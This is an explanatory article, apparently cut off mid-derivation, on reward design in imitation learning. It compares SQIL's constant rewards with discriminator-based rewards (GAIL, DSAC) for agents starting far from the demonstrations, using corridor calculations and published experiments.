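# Rewards that guide imitation agents in states far from the demonstrations

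## Imitation by reinforcement learning and the problem of distant starts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a skill from recordings of an expert's behaviour. The agent might control a robot arm or a car in a racing game. The expert is often human, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it more broadly as one or more proficient agents that supply behavioural data, most directly as pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. Imitation is useful when showing a task is easier than writing a formula that scores every way of doing it. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (Nishio, Kuyoshi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving, where a hand-written score would have to account for varied terrain and people stepping into the road,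 and an incomplete one could encourage unintended behaviour.

A recording covers only the situations that the expert met. These situations and the actions the expert took in them make up the demonstrated region. An agent can leave this region by making a mistake, or it can start outside it, as when every recording starts on the road and the agent's car starts in a field. A starting point well outside the region is called a distant start. The recordings do not show what to do there, so the agent needs another guide. The usual candidate is a reward, a number computed with the help of the recordings that scores what the agent does as it practises. It is hard to build a reward that still guides the agent far from anything the expert did.

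### States, rewards and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in a state s, which for a car might be its position, heading and speed. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′, which may be partly random. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, but later rewards count nearly in full as γ approaches 1.

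The expected size of that discounted sum is the value. V(s) is the value of a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a small example. An agent at A or B can move or stay. The only reward is +1 for each step it stays at B. A move from A reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent at A. With γ = 0.9, staying at B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent always moves from A and stays at B, the Bellman equation gives A a value of about 8.8, even though no action at A earns a reward.

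Value spreads backwards from rewarded states through the transitions that lead to them. One standard procedure starts with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the reward plus the discounted value of its successors, so each pass carries the effect of a reward one step further back. An agent that knows how its environment works can do this for every state, but one that learns by trial and error can do it only along transitions it has experienced or been given as data.

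### Cloning and its compounding errors

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses no reward. It fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, typically by maximising the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action in each demonstrated state. It needs no practice in the environment, so training is safe and takes few resources.

No fitted policy copies the expert perfectly. Santana lists limited network capacity, finite data, randomness in the environment and noisy sensors among the reasons. A small mistake puts the agent slightly off the expert's path, in a state where it has had little or no training. Its next action is therefore likely to be worse and to take it further from that path.

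Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the classic result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps. Roughly, the policy can err at each of the T steps with probability about ε, and one error may cause mistakes at up to T remaining steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes never led to more mistakes, whereas the bound allows 10. In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T.

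Later theory has revised the estimate in both directions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic factor to the learner's inability to get back on track, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) assume that the candidate policies include the expert's own and that training maximises the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's actions. They show that the shortfall then grows only linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic and follows one rule at every time step. Growth can be quadratic again when the learner must fit a separate rule for each time step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's normalised shortfall did not grow with task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when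 Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps and longer demonstrations do not help.

This dispute matters less when the agent starts far from the demonstrations. Ross and colleagues and Foster and colleagues both start the learner where the expert starts and bound how much performance it loses as it drifts. An agent with a distant start is outside the demonstrated region before it makes any error, so a low ε is no evidence of what it will do there. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the agent meets.

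Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm that addresses this problem by asking the expert again. The agent runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the agent visited, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. If the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes within a few steps, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T. DAgger could in principle handle a distant start too, but it needs an expert who is still available to answer, and often only the recorded demonstrations remain.

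### A reward for resembling the expert

Instead of cloning the expert, the agent can practise in the environment and collect a reward for resembling the expert. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, explain why this can work better. Cloning only gives the agent an incentive to copy the expert's actions in demonstrated states, while a reward collected over many steps also gives it an incentive to return to those states after straying, because it can collect more reward there.

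Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations by looking for one under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, objected that many such methods require very large amounts of computation, because they run a complete course of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. Their own method (GAIL) replaces that inner loop with a discriminator, a classifier D(s, a) that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent.

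In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy and records what it did. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of expert pairs, labelled 1, and agent pairs, labelled 0. Finally, the agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with D. In Santana's version the reward is −ln(1 − D), so a pair with D = 0.3 earns about 0.36 and a pair with D = 0.9 earns about 2.3. (The original paper uses the opposite labels, with D high for the agent.) In Santana's example of one round, a trajectory starts with a score of 0.3. The agent changes its behaviour to raise the score to 0.7, and the retrained discriminator lowers it to 0.5. This process is called adversarial training, and each side trains against the other's latest version. Ideally it ends when the discriminator can no longer tell agent pairs from expert pairs.

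Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while cloning never passed 60%. Cloning made better use of the expert's data on one task, which involved a reaching arm. GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it took about as many steps in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. It explores at random to find out which actions bring it closer to the expert, which is slow when it starts far away.

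GAIL is meant to make the agent visit states and take actions with the same frequencies as the expert. Ho and Ermon point out that an exact match would be useless in large environments, since most state-action pairs never appear in a finite recording and exact matching would forbid the agent from ever visiting them. From a distant start, an exact match is impossible because the agent's first state is already outside the recording. A discriminator is less strict because it is usually a neural network that returns a score for any state and action, seen or unseen. A reward that comes from a function fitted to data, as this one does, is called a learned reward. With a constant reward, the designer instead fixes the values in advance, at +1 for demonstration data and 0 for the agent's own.

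### From values to actions: soft Q-learning

Both Reddy and colleagues and Nishio and colleagues build on soft Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent does not always take the action with the highest value. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in the state. The value of a state becomes the logarithm of that sum, and the form of the Bellman equation is otherwise unchanged. Nishio and colleagues also divide the values by a "temperature", which sets how random the policy is.

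Only differences in Q between actions affect the policy. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the agent chooses the better action about 73% of the time if their values differ by 1. With a difference of 0.01, that falls to 50.25%, so the agent chooses almost at random.

The formula also helps explain why cloning fails away from the demonstrations. Cloning alone can train Q by raising the values of the expert's actions relative to the others. Reddy and colleagues observe that such training does not account for where actions lead, so Q may take arbitrary values in states unlike the demonstrated ones. An agent that follows these values has no particular tendency to return to the demonstrated states.

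### The distant start

Soft Q imitation learning, Reddy and colleagues' method, essentially gives a positive reward in the demonstrated region and zero everywhere else. An agent that starts far from this region is therefore on a reward plateau, a set of states over which the reward is constant and so favours no direction. In the Bellman equation, the immediate reward there is the same for every action, so any preference has to come from the value of the next state. But the neighbouring states are also on the plateau, and their values depend on those of their own neighbours. Until a chain of experienced transitions connects the start to the demonstrated region, the reward gives the agent no grounds for preferring a step towards it to a step away.

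The difficulty remains even when the agent learns from stored recordings. Soft Q-learning can learn from transitions the agent never made, so the demonstrated states can acquire high values before the agent gets near them. But the recordings don't cover the states between the agent and the demonstrations, so the agent has to reach the demonstrated states by wandering. In practice, a neural network's initial weights and the way it generalises will give actions slightly different values on the plateau, but there is no general reason for these differences to favour actions that lead towards the demonstrations.

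Nishio and colleagues write that if the initial state differs greatly from the demonstrations, almost all the rewards around it are zero. They add that value spreads only when the agent keeps exploring and happens to arrive near a demonstrated state, and that the discount rate strongly affects the outcome. The discount rate matters even after the agent arrives, because value shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back towards the start. They propose a learned reward that gives credit for behaviour close to the demonstrations, even in unseen states.

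Standard tests can easily miss this. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, complain that common benchmarks evaluate agents under the same conditions they trained in. Their maze environment lets researchers keep the walls fixed and move only the starting tile.

An even simpler layout, a corridor one cell wide, is enough to compare rewards. The demonstrated region lies at one end and begins at cell 0. The expert never visited any cell from 1 upwards. The agent starts at cell d, d steps away, and the corridor continues behind it. Its two actions, "towards" and "away", each move it one cell.

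Three questions about a reward can have different answers in this corridor. One is whether the reward gives any signal at cell d, meaning that the values of "towards" and "away" differ enough to shift the policy from choosing each with equal probability. A reward that differs from state to state may still fail here if the differences are tiny.

A signal can also point in the wrong direction. A function fitted to data returns some number at cell d, but the data constrain it mainly where they were collected, so its values may not rise toward cell 0. If they rise in the opposite direction, the agent will move away from the expert. This is worse than wandering, because a wandering agent has some chance of reaching the expert.

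The choice of reward can also affect whether training settles. With a constant reward, each stored transition keeps the same reward throughout training, but a discriminator retrains on the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward at cell d can change while the agent is still learning to respond to it. A slope that led towards the demonstrations in one round may be flat or reversed in the next.

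## A constant reward for demonstrations: soft Q imitation learning

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) uses only a constant reward of +1 for each transition in the demonstrations and 0 for each of the agent's own, with no discriminator. Reddy and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept that such a simple reward can work as well as adversarial training.

SQIL stores transitions in two buffers. One holds all the expert's transitions (s, a, s′) throughout training. The other starts empty and fills with the agent's own transitions, dropping the oldest once it is full. In each round of training, the agent acts with its current policy and stores the resulting transition. It then draws a batch, half from each buffer, and adjusts the neural network that computes Q to reduce a loss.

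The loss measures how far Q is from satisfying the Bellman equation. For a buffer D and a reward r, the squared soft Bellman error is

δ²(D, r) = average over D of [Q(s, a) − (r + γ · V(s′))]²

where V(s′) is the soft value of the next state, ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)). SQIL minimises

δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ · δ²(D_agent, 0)

The weight λ sets how much the agent's own data count, and its default is 1. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the next state is worth 50. An expert transition into that state pulls Q(s, a) towards 1 + 49.5 = 50.5, and an agent transition into it pulls Q(s, a) towards 49.5. Most of each target comes from the value of the next state rather than from the reward.

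The reward depends only on whether the expert or the agent made the transition. If the agent reaches a demonstrated state and takes the expert's action there, the new transition still gets a reward of 0. The agent can nevertheless learn to prefer that action, because the network has a single value for that state and action, and training on the expert's copies of the transition keeps raising it.

SQIL needs only small changes to an existing Q-learning program. The version in the open-source library `imitation` uses the same rewards and half-and-half batches, but it uses ordinary deep Q-learning, without the soft value. Its documentation has a warning that the word "soft" could mislead.

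### Why demonstrated states gain value before the agent visits them

SQIL raises the values of demonstrated states by replaying the demonstrations. The soft value of a state is slightly higher than the value of its best action, which in effect rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. The calculations below leave out this entropy bonus for simplicity.

Suppose that all values start at 0 and γ = 0.99. After one full pass over the recordings, each demonstrated action has a value of 1. A second pass adds the discounted value of the next state, which raises the action's value to 1.99, and a third raises it to 2.97. If the expert's behaviour can continue forever, the value approaches 100. These updates can all happen before the agent takes its first step. In GAIL's original form, however, the policy learns only from new experience that the agent collects, so a high score for the expert's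 behaviour doesn't help until the agent does something similar.

Value then spreads to undemonstrated states through the agent's own data. When the agent moves from an undemonstrated state to a demonstrated state with a value of 100, that step has a target of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The step before it has a target of about 98, and so on back along the agent's path.

Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Value from Observations*, put this in terms of probability. They give rewards of 1 and 0 to recordings that lack the expert's actions, and learn only the value of states. Under these rewards, the value becomes

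V(s_t) = E[ p(expert | s_t) + γ · p(expert | s_{t+1}) + γ² · p(expert | s_{t+2}) + … ]

where p(expert | s) is the probability that an occurrence of state s in the mixed data came from the expert. The expectation follows the behaviour in those data. A state is worth something if the data connect it to states that the expert visited, and worth more if the connection is short. If no connection exists, exact calculation gives it a value of zero, even if it happens to lie close to the demonstrated region.

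Experiments on long tasks suggest that replaying the demonstrations makes a large difference. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to cross mazes in which hidden disturbances such as wind affected both the movement and the sensors. Every method compared here corrected for these disturbances. A version of GAIL reached 84.6% of the expert's performance in a maze that takes about 300 steps, 13.1% in one that takes about 700, and 0% in one that takes more than 1,000. Tagor and colleagues explain that the agent had to find the whole route by exploring before the discriminator could give it a useful signal about the later parts. Their two methods based on soft Q-learning, one of them a version of SQIL, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. But these tasks were long because the expert's own route was long, so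 the results show that SQIL can carry value along a demonstrated route, which is easier than carrying it to a place where no demonstration went.

### The link to regularised cloning

Reddy and colleagues also derive SQIL from behavioural cloning. Cloning trains a policy built from Q-values by minimising −ln π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. For the soft Q-learning policy, this loss equals V(s) − Q(s, a), so it does not constrain Q outside the demonstrated states.

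Regularised cloning, which they adapted from earlier work by Bilal Piot and colleagues, adds a constraint there. Any set of Q-values implies a reward, which comes from solving the Bellman equation for r:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · V(s′)

The method adds a penalty of λR² for each transition in both buffers, which pushes the implied reward R towards zero. Because R depends on the value of the next state, the penalty also links each transition's Q-value to the value of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent transition leads into a demonstrated state of high value. Its implied reward is close to zero only if its own Q-value is also high, so the penalty spreads the high value back to the state where the transition began.

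For a demonstrated transition, the full loss is V(s) − Q(s, a) + λR². Replacing Q(s, a) with R + γV(s′) gives

V(s) − γV(s′) − R + λR²

Completing the square turns the last two terms into λ(R − 1/(2λ))², minus a constant that does not affect training. This is a squared soft Bellman error with a reward of 1/(2λ), which equals +1 when λ = 1/2. For the agent's own transitions, the penalty is already a squared soft Bellman error with a reward of 0. These are the two parts of SQIL's loss, and the positive reward for demonstrations comes from the cloning loss.

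Each demonstrated step leaves V(s) − γV(s′) over. To deal with these terms, Reddy and colleagues set γ to 1. The sum over a recording from s₀ to s_T then telescopes:

(V(s₀) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₁) − V(s₂)) + … = V(s₀) − V(s_T)

They take s_T to be an absorbing state, an artificial state that an episode enters when it ends and never leaves, and give it a value of 0, so only V(s₀) remains. Regularised cloning is therefore equivalent, up to constant weights, to SQIL plus a penalty on V(s₀), the value of the recording's first state.

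The derivation makes SQIL's rewards less arbitrary, but it does not prove that SQIL and regularised cloning behave alike. SQIL drops the V(s₀) term, and the sum telescopes only without discounting. With γ below 1, each later state in the recording also leaves a term of (1 − γ)V(s). For γ = 0.99 and a recording of 1,000 steps, these terms add up to about ten times the value of a typical state, so discounted SQIL is further from regularised cloning than the derivation suggests.

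### How far the value reaches

Suppose the agent in the corridor, d cells from the demonstrated region, has explored every cell and its Q-values have converged. Suppose also that copying the expert at cell 0 gives a reward of +1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, cell 0 has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a cell at distance d has a value of 100 × 0.99^d. These are ordinary Q-values, without the entropy bonus.

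A step towards the region leads to cell d − 1 and is worth 100 × 0.99^d. A step away leads to cell d + 1 and is worth 100 × 0.99^(d+2). The advantage of stepping towards the region is the difference:

100 × 0.99^d × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.99 × 0.99^d

Under the exp(Q) rule, the agent's odds of choosing "towards" over "away" are the exponential of this advantage. The last column of the table gives the average number of steps an agent moving at random takes to reach cell 0 from the closed end of a corridor of length d.

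| Distance d | Value, γ = 0.99 | Advantage, γ = 0.99 | Odds, γ = 0.99 | Odds, γ = 0.999 | Steps at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 1.80 | about 6 | about 7.2 | about 100 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 0.73 | about 2.1 | about 6.1 | about 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.013 | about 1.01 | about 3.4 | about 250,000 |

At a distance of 10, the agent steps towards the region about 86% of the time. At 100 this falls to 67%, which is still a useful drift. At 500 it is 50.3%, so the agent moves almost at random, even though its values are exactly right and are higher for steps towards the region.

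Raising γ to 0.999 restores the signal at 500 cells, where the odds become about 3.4, but it makes the values harder to learn. The advantage is a fraction 1 − γ² of the cell's value. With γ = 0.99 that is about 2%, so the network can be off by about 1% before errors start to hide the better action. With γ = 0.999 the advantage is only 0.2% of the value. Learning also slows down, because each full pass of Bellman updates guarantees only that the largest error is multiplied by at most γ. Cutting that error to a hundredth takes up to about 460 passes with γ = 0.99 and 4,600 with γ = 0.999.

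A larger reward also moves the odds further from 1. If each demonstrated step earned +100, the odds at 500 cells would be about 3.7 even with γ = 0.99. But this is the same as lowering the policy's temperature by a factor of 100, so closer to the region the agent would almost always follow its current values, whether or not they are right, and explore very little.

The entropy bonus makes the pull of the demonstrated region even weaker than in the table, and the pull fades over a shorter distance. At a temperature of 1, an agent that chooses at random between two actions collects a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, at every step. Over an endless run with γ = 0.99, these bonuses add up to a discounted total of 69, compared with 100 for copying the expert without any randomness.

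All these odds assume that the agent has already explored the corridor. Until it first reaches cell 0, it can only wander, and the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the distance, whatever the value of γ. If the corridor extends as far behind the agent as in front, reaching cell 0 takes 3d² steps on average, or 750,000 for d = 500. A car on an open field can go wrong in more ways, so it could take much longer.

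### Two tests from unfamiliar starts

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL from starting states that were not in the recordings. Their first test used Car Racing, a game in which the agent sees a track from above. They gave the agents 20 recordings of an expert that always started parallel to the road, but started the agents with the car turned 90 degrees, facing the grass. The recordings contained no state in which the car pointed far from the direction of the road. The score is the average reward over 100 episodes after training.

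The second test used Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. The demonstrations were 100 recorded landings, and the agents started from a position the expert had never visited. The score is the best success rate over any 100 consecutive episodes during training. The researchers also ran SQIL with parts switched off to find out which ones mattered.

| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, turned 90° | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, unvisited start |
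|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 704 ± 79 | 480 ± 11 | 0.89 ± 0.31 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |
| SQIL | 704 ± 6 | 375 ± 19 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| GAIL | −66 ± 8 | −97 ± 3 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | 698 ± 10 | −45 ± 18 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Random actions | −68 ± 4 | −21 ± 56 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.30 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | – | – | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL without its own data (λ = 0) | – | – | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |
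| SQIL with random practice | – | – | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
| Regularised cloning | – | – | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.02 |

The figures after the ± are standard errors, over three training runs in Car Racing and five in Lunar Lander.

With the car turned, SQIL reached 78% of the expert's score. The agent learned to turn tightly through the grass, return to the road, straighten up and drive on as the expert did. The cloned policy tended to drive straight ahead into the grass, although it had matched the expert almost exactly from the usual start. GAIL used the same learning algorithm as SQIL here and differed only in its reward, but it did no better than random actions even from the usual start. Its failure with the car turned is therefore not evidence about the effect of distance from the demonstrations. It more likely failed because discriminators are hard to train on images, which is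 Reddy and colleagues' explanation.

Lunar Lander is the fairer comparison, because GAIL worked well there from the usual start. From the unvisited start, GAIL fell to 0.67, while SQIL scored 0.89. Reddy and colleagues had corrected this version of GAIL for a bias about ending episodes. The original version, whose bias suits a task that ends with a landing, reached 0.98.

The results with parts of SQIL switched off support the explanation that value propagates back to the start. With γ = 0, an action's value no longer depends on where it leads, and success from the unvisited start dropped from 0.89 to 0.41. Without the agent's own transitions, success dropped to 0.12, little better than cloning. When the agent practised with random actions, success also fell by about half, presumably because it collected few transitions from the later stages of a good landing. From the usual start, none of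 these changes lowered success by more than 0.06.

Still, the 0.41 with γ = 0 is well above the 0.07 of cloning, even though no value propagates between states. In that setting, the loss only pulls Q towards 1 for demonstrated pairs and towards 0 for the agent's own. Some of SQIL's success must therefore come from how the network generalises from demonstrated states to similar ones. This generalisation should help less as the start moves further away and resembles the demonstrations less.

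Regularised cloning scored 0.66 from the start that the demonstrations never visited, although the derivation shows that it is closely related to SQIL. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the extra V(s₀) term, which lowers the value of the state where the demonstrations begin, explains the difference.

SQIL did well from starts where cloning was useless, so a constant reward does not always fail outside the demonstrated region. But Nishio and colleagues warned about starts that differ greatly from the demonstrations, and neither test went that far. The turned car was still on the track, one tight turn away from a demonstrated state. The lander's start was new, but gravity brings the craft down to heights that the recordings cover, whatever the agent does. In terms of the corridor, both starts are probably closer to d = 10, where the arithmetic also predicts that SQIL should work, than to d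 = 500. A sharper test would move the start away from the demonstrations in stages and record where SQIL starts to fail.

In Reddy and colleagues' other experiments, SQIL beat cloning on three Atari games and did about as well as GAIL on two simulated walking and running tasks. These experiments did not start the agent in unfamiliar states, so they do not settle the question.

### A reward that fades as the agent improves

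SQIL gives each stored transition a fixed reward, but the reward that the agent in effect learns from does change. As the agent gets better at copying the expert, more and more expert-like transitions enter its own buffer with a reward of 0. For a given state and action, the network sees a mixture of ones and zeros and learns something close to their average. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives this average for λ = 1. With the weight λ included, it is

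effective reward = ρ_E / (ρ_E + λ · ρ_A)

where ρ_E and ρ_A are the shares of the expert's and the agent's data that consist of that state and action. Suppose that a pair makes up 2% of the expert's data and that λ = 1. The effective reward is 1 if the agent has never produced the pair, and 1/2 once the pair also makes up 2% of the agent's data.

Reddy and colleagues state that the effective reward never falls below 1/(1 + λ), because half of every batch comes from the demonstrations. Without that balance, the reward would approach zero as agent data accumulated. But under the formula, this floor holds only for pairs that the agent produces no more often than the expert. If one pair comes to make up 6% of the agent's data, its effective reward falls to 1/4.

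Halving the reward halves every advantage in the corridor. With γ = 0.99, the odds of stepping towards the region drop from about 6 to 2.5 at a distance of 10, and from 2.1 to 1.4 at a distance of 100. The decay should do little harm while the agent is still searching for the demonstrated region, because its buffer contains few expert-like transitions. The risk comes later, when the agent's success adds more of these transitions to the buffer and so weakens the signal that led it there.

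The two tests from unfamiliar starts reveal little about this danger, because Reddy and colleagues used very small weights in them. In Car Racing λ was 0.01, which puts the floor at 0.99, and in Lunar Lander it was one millionth, so the reward hardly decayed. They used the default of 1 in all their other environments. Even a weight of one millionth mattered, since setting λ to 0 cut success to 0.12. Such a small weight can still shape the values in states the expert never visited, because there are no demonstrations there to offset the agent's data.

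To avoid problems from the decay, Reddy and colleagues stop training once the squared soft Bellman error settles at its minimum, and they report no loss of performance when they do. SQIL proved fragile in some later tests. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) reports occasional drops in its performance on simple control tasks and worse instability on simulated walking robots. It adds that a practitioner normally has no true reward to monitor, so cannot see when performance starts to fall. In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues report that SQIL's performance collapsed on the simulated robots they tested. Ciosek, however, rebuilt SQIL and four other methods for four robots of the same kind, and found that all except cloning worked well with 16 recorded episodes. SQIL took about 95 minutes for 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 214 for GAIL. The collapse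 evidently does not always happen, but these tests do not establish what causes it.

Reddy and colleagues' stopping rule needs no true reward, because the Bellman error is always available. However, it could stop training too soon when the agent starts far from the demonstrations. While the agent wanders on the reward plateau, values near zero satisfy the Bellman equation there almost perfectly, and the values in the demonstrated region can settle through replay alone. The error may then appear to have reached its minimum before the agent has found a route from the plateau to the demonstrated region.

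Swamy and colleagues attribute the instability to the fixed labels. They describe SQIL as a degenerate case of their own algorithm, AdRIL, with a discriminator that never updates. AdRIL recomputes its reward as the agent's behaviour changes. In its simplest form, it gives +1 to the expert's data and a small negative reward to the agent's earlier behaviour where that differs from the expert's, which restores a guarantee on the quality of the result. The reward is 0 everywhere else, so it is still flat across states that neither the expert nor the agent has visited.

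*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a theoretical basis for constant rewards. It starts from a measure of the difference between the expert's behaviour and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. Minimising this measure is equivalent to reinforcement learning with one fixed reward for the expert's data and another for the agent's, plus a term for randomness. In the simplest case the rewards are +1 and −1. No setting that gives the agent's data any weight produces SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, so the result does not cover SQIL exactly. Switching to −1 would also not guide an agent far from the demonstrations, because every step there would receive the same reward.

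Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that SQIL visits the same states as often as the expert does, even with unlimited demonstrations. Ciosek proves such a result for a slightly different reward, which is +1 whenever the agent itself takes a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 otherwise. This reward does not decay, because the agent is rewarded for its own successes. If the expert is deterministic, there are enough demonstrations and the agent finds the best policy for this reward, it will visit each state and take each action there about as often as the expert does. The theorem cannot extend to experts who act partly at random, because under a fixed reward some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

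The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For an environment with only 100 states, where the expert's behaviour takes 10 steps to settle into its long-run pattern, a guarantee to within 0.1 requires about 8 billion demonstrated steps. Ciosek notes that the bound can be very loose, and in his experiments a few episodes were often enough. A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't limit how long an agent that starts far from the demonstrations can take to reach the demonstrated region. Ciosek measures performance as an average over an endless run and assumes that the starting point makes no difference in the long run, so the time taken to reach that region, however long, doesn't affect the average.

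## A learned state-action reward: Discriminator Soft Actor Critic

Nishio and colleagues proposed Discriminator Soft Actor Critic (DSAC) as a version of SQIL that copes better with states outside the demonstrations. It keeps SQIL's two buffers and still replays the demonstrations, but replaces the constant rewards with a learned one. Their main objection to constant rewards is that they leave an agent that starts far from the demonstrations on a reward plateau. They also wanted a reward with more detail than 1 or 0, because SQIL gives an agent transition that nearly matches the expert's the same 0 as one that looks nothing like it.

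The name comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a form of soft Q-learning for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. An agent cannot compute exp(Q) for infinitely many actions, so SAC trains two kinds of network. The critic learns Q, and the actor learns to choose actions roughly as the exp(Q) rule would.

### The log-odds reward

DSAC's discriminator D(s, a) is an ordinary classifier. Its training minimises

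−(average over demonstrations of ln D(s, a)) − (average over agent data of ln(1 − D(s, a)))

The first part is small when D is close to 1 on the expert's pairs, and the second is small when D is close to 0 on the agent's. The reward is then

R(s, a) = ln D(s, a) − ln(1 − D(s, a))

This is the logarithm of the odds that the pair came from the expert. The table compares it with the GAIL reward from earlier, −ln(1 − D).

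| D | DSAC reward R | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 |

The two rewards nearly agree on pairs that look like the expert's. They differ most at the bottom of the table, which covers the pairs that an agent will encounter if it starts far from the demonstrations. Moving from a state with D = 0.001 to one with D = 0.01 raises GAIL's reward by less than 0.01, but it raises R by 2.3. A classifier network normally computes a number of any size and then maps it into the range from 0 to 1 to get D. R reverses that mapping, so small differences in D far from the demonstrations still change the reward noticeably.

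DSAC takes its reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced. AIRL's discriminator includes the agent's current policy, π: D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function. DSAC uses a plain classifier instead, a choice that later evidence supports. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings and found that including the policy in the discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC.

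A perfect discriminator would return ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A), where ρ_E and ρ_A are again the shares of the expert's and the agent's data made up of a given state-action pair. R would then equal ln ρ_E − ln ρ_A. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that an agent that maximises this reward minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between its behaviour and the expert's.

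Under this theory, R gives no guidance to an agent that starts far from the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues point out that the divergence infinitely penalizes visiting even one state that the expert never visits. An agent that starts in such a state incurs the penalty whatever it does next, so every policy scores equally badly. If R does guide the agent there in practice, it is because a real discriminator is imperfect. It is a smooth function and may give higher scores to states that look slightly more like the demonstrations.

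The corridor shows roughly how much such a slope could help. Suppose the discriminator returns D = 0.5 at cell 0, and R falls by 0.01 with each cell beyond it, whichever action the agent takes. At cell 500, R is −5 and D is about 0.007. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 1, stepping towards the region is then worth about 1.97 more than stepping away, because the small differences in reward add up over the next hundred or so steps. This makes the odds of stepping towards the region about 7 to 1, compared with about 1.01 to 1 for SQIL at the same distance.

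The agent also doesn't have to find cell 0 first. Neighbouring cells already have different rewards, so it can learn almost the whole advantage while wandering around cell 500, whereas SQIL's agent needed 750,000 steps on average to reach the region. But this only helps if the reward rises toward the expert, and no expert data constrain the direction of the slope at cell 500. If R rose by 0.01 per cell in the other direction, the odds would be about 7 to 1 that the agent walks away from the expert.

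### From SQIL's loss to DSAC's

Nishio and colleagues derive their loss from behavioural cloning, much as Reddy and colleagues did for SQIL. With a temperature of α, the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), and the cloning loss for a demonstrated pair is (V(s) − Q(s, a))/α. Write r̂ for the reward that the Q-values imply, Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Regularised cloning penalised r̂ for being different from 0. The corresponding penalty for DSAC pulls r̂ towards R instead, with a weight of λ:

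(V(s) − Q(s, a))/α + λ(r̂ − R)²

Replacing Q(s, a) with r̂ + γV(s′) and completing the square gives

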